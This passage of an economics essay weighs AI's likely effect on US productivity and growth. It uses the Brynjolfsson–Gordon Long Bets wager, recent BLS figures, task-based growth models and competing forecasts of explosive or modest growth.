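Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet $400 on the website Long Bets over the growth of output per hour in American private business outside farming. Under the terms McAfee quotes, Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because the average for the 2010s had been only 1.1 percent.

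The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which came out on November 5.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

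Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. The bureau counts from one quarter earlier than the bet, which should make little difference. If productivity growth since early 2020 has been about 2.2 percent a year, he needs only about 1 percent a year from now until the end of 2029 to win. He would win even if productivity growth returned to its 2007 to 2019 rate and AI added nothing.

### What caused the pickup

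In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". His evidence, Ma explains, was that the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP had kept growing at a healthy rate. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

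The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.3 percent. The figure for 2024 was 2.7 percent when Marketplace interviewed the two economists and has since been revised to 3.2. The revisions help Brynjolfsson's bet but weaken his explanation, because they make 2024 the best year, and few firms were using AI then. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 6 percent of American companies used it in early 2025. If those companies produced 6 percent of output, they would have needed to raise their output per hour by nearly 30 percent in a single year to account for the difference between 3.2 percent and the earlier rate of 1.5. AI users may be larger than average, but the required gain would still be large. The best-known study of AI at work, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, found that customer service agents became about 14 percent more productive on average, and novices as much as 34 percent.

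Carollo and colleagues likewise find that the productivity pickup mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. They find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and write that most firms use it lightly or not at all, but they think it will likely have large and lasting effects. Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win, agrees that generative AI is too young to show in national statistics. He thinks the gains so far probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s. If so, the pickup would still be an effect of AI, though McAfee's account of Rock's view includes no figures to support it.

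Another explanation, from the Washington think tank CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let the extra workers go. Output per hour rises when a firm sheds idle staff, even without new technology or methods. This explanation fits 2024 well, when output grew by 3.2 percent and hours did not grow. It fits 2026 less well, because firms can shed the same spare workers only once and productivity is still growing by about 2 percent a year.

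The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that TFP in private business outside farming grew by 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent in the previous business cycle. So extra equipment and a better-educated workforce do not explain the whole improvement. But firms can raise TFP by shedding idle workers as well as by adopting new technology.

The technology sector provides stronger evidence. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma also quotes, noted that output in information and communications rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was already contributing a great deal. In other sectors, the reorganisation that the J-curve requires seems hardly to have started. The Economist's article cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues, in which executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week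 and nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in productivity. On balance, the recent figures reflect the years after the pandemic more than they reflect AI.

### Frey's case for a small effect

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) comes close to Gordon's conclusion by a different route. He thinks the United States would be lucky if AI matched even the short boom of the computer age. He cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity grew by 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025.

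His main argument is that people have to check what AI produces. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could mostly trust the result. A spreadsheet given bad numbers will pass them on, but it still calculates correctly. Generative AI produces whole pieces of work, which can be wrong and still look convincing. Where somebody has to answer for the result, as in law or medicine, a person with the relevant knowledge must check it, which reduces the time saved. Frey calls this the "verification tax". In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for an emergency court motion containing citations that AI had made up. The opposing lawyers found the errors, which the firm's own reviewers had not caught.

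The size of the tax depends on the work. Frey contrasts the customer service study, where the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge, with a randomized trial of experienced programmers working on software they knew well. Access to AI made the programmers about 19 percent slower, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so have fewer people able to do the checking.

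The programming trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence from METR, the organisation that ran the trial, that new models can complete longer and longer programming tasks. This only partly answers Frey, because longer tasks also leave more to check. Driverless cars may offer a better reply. A driverless car saves no labour while a test driver has to watch the road, so for years the verification tax applied in full. Waymo avoided most of it once it trusted its software enough to remove the driver. It still employs remote staff and has to correct mistakes, but nobody checks every turn of the wheel. Reaching that point took Waymo and its predecessor at Google about a decade, which suggests that Frey is right about the delay and may be wrong about the eventual limit.

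### What the bet can settle

The bet is a reasonable test of Gordon's growth forecast. He predicted growth of 1.3 percent a year for the whole economy, while the bet covers only business outside farming, which produces about 76 percent of GDP. If productivity in the rest of the economy did not grow, 1.8 percent growth in business would mean about 1.4 percent overall, close to his forecast. The present business rate of 2.2 percent would mean about 1.7 percent overall.

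The bet is much less informative about AI. It depends on how much productivity grows, whatever the cause, and several of the years that count came before most firms had heard of generative AI. The threshold is also low. American business productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so Brynjolfsson could win Gordon's $400 with growth a little below normal, even if Gordon is right that AI is no revolution. Transformative growth would be about 10 percent a year or more, a rate that doubles output in about seven years, compared with about 32 years at 2.2 percent.

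If Gordon wins, it may be because of a recession or because firms need more than a decade to reorganise. American factories switched to electricity mostly between 1915 and 1929, so a sceptic would have won a ten-year bet about electricity made when Edison began selling power in Manhattan.

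## What growth models say about AI's effect

Gordon judges a new technology by comparing it with an old one. Growth economists who study AI mostly calculate how much of the economy's work it could do, how much cheaper that work would become, and whether the remaining work would hold back the rest of the economy. Unlike Mokyr, Dourado, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who argue with Gordon directly, these economists did not set out to answer him, but their results bear on whether his comparison can tell us much about AI as a whole.

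### Adding up the cost savings

The simplest calculation relies on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes some tasks a little cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage fall in their cost. For example, when tasks that account for 10 percent of costs become 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 2 percent. Even an astonishing technology can therefore add little to TFP if the work it does was never a large expense.

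The country's professional drivers together cost about 0.7 percent of GDP, which limits the saving from replacing them, however good the software is. So Hulten's theorem supports Gordon on trucks and taxis. AI as a whole could affect far more tasks, and economists disagree about how many.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

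| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years (the product)** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. Acemoglu's forecast would raise Gordon's growth figure from 1.3 percent a year to just under 1.4, while theirs would raise it to about 2. Acemoglu's total looks low beside the 1.7 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected from driverless vehicles alone, though their estimate is based on numbers of workers and his on costs.

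More recent inputs cover an even wider range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AI developer Anthropic's own institute, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks, and it more than doubles productivity there. The MIT Stone Center lists TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years for the three scenarios. GDP would be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI, partly because firms would also invest in more capital. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 32 percent figure is the result of optimistic inputs, not a forecast.

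Almost all studies of AI's effect on growth are about how far AI could raise productivity, and few are about what people would do with the extra output, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Gordon's comparison has an advantage over them because he asks what an invention lets people do. A list of savings on existing tasks would have missed much of what was new about the car.

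### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, because a task's share of costs shifts as the task gets cheaper. The effect of a large change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. If it is below one, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits total output. A hospital with unlimited instant diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after, which makes nursing a weak link.

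Suppose the elasticity is one half, all tasks start with equal shares of costs, and workers stay in their current tasks. Output then behaves like the average speed of a journey with several legs. If a leg that took a share *s* of the time now takes none, the journey takes 1 − *s* times as long, and average speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Output rises by the same factor if a share *s* of tasks becomes infinitely productive. Each of the other columns changes one assumption.

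| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5, workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.05 | × 1.02 | × 1.11 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.35 | × 4 |
| 95% | × 20 | × 3.6 | × 400 |

A single use such as driving belongs near the top of the table, where even doing the task perfectly adds little to output. Each additional task matters more further down. In the first column, going from 5 to 10 percent of tasks raises output by about 6 percent, but going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. The effect of AI as a whole therefore depends mostly on which tasks it can't do, and we can learn little about that from driverless cars.

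In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to actual industries. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited productivity in the tasks it performs would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Unlimited productivity in half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, would raise output by 50 percent with the same elasticity, and by less than 20 percent with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. These figures come from their March draft, which they marked as preliminary; they published their latest version in November.

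They choose a low elasticity partly because of what happened to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This suggests a different explanation for the slow growth Gordon observes since 1970. Computers may have improved enormously at tasks that were not holding the economy back.

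### If AI also does the research

The calculations so far treat AI as a way to produce existing goods more cheaply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) also consider what happens if AI produces new ideas. They see AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny, and mention self-driving cars as an example of machines doing work they could not do before.

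In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, growth in output per person equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of work that people still do. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and machines do a third of the work, output per person grows by 1.5 percent. If machines do two thirds, it grows by 3 percent. The model implies that growth should have sped up throughout the twentieth century as machines took over more work, but it was roughly constant for most of the century.

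Aghion and colleagues explain the difference with Baumol's cost disease. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", so it can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything.

Research could break the pattern because more output pays for more machines, which find new ideas that raise output further. But new ideas usually get harder to find, as in Gordon's complaint that drug companies spend more and more to get less. A simplified equation from Jones and Tonetti shows how growth depends on which effect is stronger. When technology has reached *X* times its present level, its growth rate is *g* × *X*^(Φ − 1), where *g* is its present growth rate and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. When Φ is 1, the growth rate is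 constant. When Φ is 2, doubling the level of technology also doubles its growth rate, and a starting rate of 2 percent a year leads to infinite output after 50 years, which economists call a singularity. In practice some physical limit would stop it earlier, but growth could become very fast before then.

Even strong feedback won't produce a singularity if people remain essential to research. In Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, an account of this work for general readers, growth accelerates rapidly only if machines can do all the inventing. If the parts left to people are important enough, growth stays steady. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example: a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

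AI may learn to make that choice too. Physical experiments could be a harder obstacle to remove, since a clinical trial takes months or years however quickly someone designs it. Korinek and colleagues find that, because of such physical tasks, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

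Gordon's comparison of driverless cars with the automobile leaves out research. Neither technology invents anything, so comparing them cannot show how much AI might affect growth through research.

In *The Third Great Transition*, the economist Oded Galor (2026) argues that AI's effect could arrive with little warning, because an apparently stable growth rate can hide an approaching break as large as the Industrial Revolution. In his theory, AI keeps improving, but each improvement adds less relative to the overall state of technology, so productivity growth stays level. Once AI can innovate by itself, growth moves to a much higher steady rate or keeps accelerating. If Galor is right, the modest growth of the last twenty years, which Gordon cites against AI, is weak evidence about the next twenty. But growth could also be steady because no break is coming, and like the J-curve, the theory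 is consistent with almost any disappointing figure until the break comes.

### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti use past automation to estimate how quickly growth could speed up. In their model, firms switch a task from workers to machines when the machines become as cheap as the workers, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people.

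By one estimate, machines in American private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers from 1950 to 2023. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

Both results depend on how many tasks firms automated, and the evidence for that is weak. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool estimated that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than workers, and their account of past growth largely fails.

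They then simulate two futures in which automation speeds up both production and research. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the first 75 years, there is no visible difference between a case where machines eventually do every task and one where people always keep 3 percent of tasks.

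In the second future, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

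The feedback measure Φ is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast machines improve. The American economy has not followed the faster path so far: business productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. Even the slower path is more optimistic than Gordon's forecast that growth will fall.

The slower path assumes that AI will resemble tractors and spreadsheets, which is disputed. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does.

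Jones has since joined the AI company Anthropic. He has been a paid employee there, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles.

### The case for explosive growth

The best argument for transformative growth treats AI as extra workers rather than a better tool. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then researchers at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed it in detail. They asked whether AI could make growth about ten times as fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* puts that at 30 percent a year for the world economy, enough to double it every two to three years.

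The argument begins with population. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much using existing ideas. If the larger workforce also finds more ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who in turn found more ideas. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can use its earnings to add AI workers within months, whereas a child takes two decades to grow up.

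Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating many tasks in a short time would cause a burst of growth. For example, if machines gain unlimited productivity in 30 percent of tasks and the workers move to the rest, output roughly doubles. That adds about 2.4 percent a year if it happens over thirty years, and nearly 20 percent a year if it happens over four. The burst then ends unless machines take over more tasks. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but they don't rule out double-digit growth before output reaches that limit.

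They also examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, and that AI able to broadly replace human labour "could plausibly" cause it.

In later models, AI can cause explosive growth after automating a surprisingly small share of tasks. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth if automation is equal across all sectors, including research. In that model, automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring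 on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

These thresholds are hard to reconcile with history. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines took over nearly half of all tasks between 1950 and 2023 without any explosion in growth. An optimist can reply that this took 73 years, and that earlier machines replaced few researchers. Besiroglu also points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. Those countries could copy existing technology. The United States would have to invent most of the technology it needed, so their example supports the optimists' case only if AI can automate research.

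### Double-digit growth within fifteen years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but much less optimistic about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

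One recommended approach to forecasting growth is to ask first how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. At 10 percent a year, the economy would be about four times as large after fifteen years. This method helps catch careless forecasts, but it can't show that a fourfold increase is impossible.

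They mainly argue that theories of explosive growth depend on five assumptions all being true. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the goods that machines produce, rather than shift to things that still need human work or scarce materials. There must be buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. And it must automate research and development well enough to make technology grow explosively.

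The second assumption is the weak-links problem seen from the buyer's side. If AI makes legal advice almost free, clients may spend the savings on housing or personal care, where output grows slowly. The assumptions are not independent, though. AI that automated research might also design the robots needed to extend automation to the whole economy, so the five assumptions are more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

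Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests the most extreme predictions, but they would still win if growth reached 12 percent, which they argue is extremely unlikely.

The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covered academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. When the researchers asked respondents to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the prediction for 2050 was 3.5 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

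Gordon's forecast of 0.9 percent annual growth in output per person implies GDP growth of about 1.5 percent, if the population grows about half a percent a year. Moll and Imas's baseline is about three times as high. Moll and Imas share Gordon's distrust of spectacular predictions, but his forecast would be badly wrong if growth came anywhere near 4 percent.
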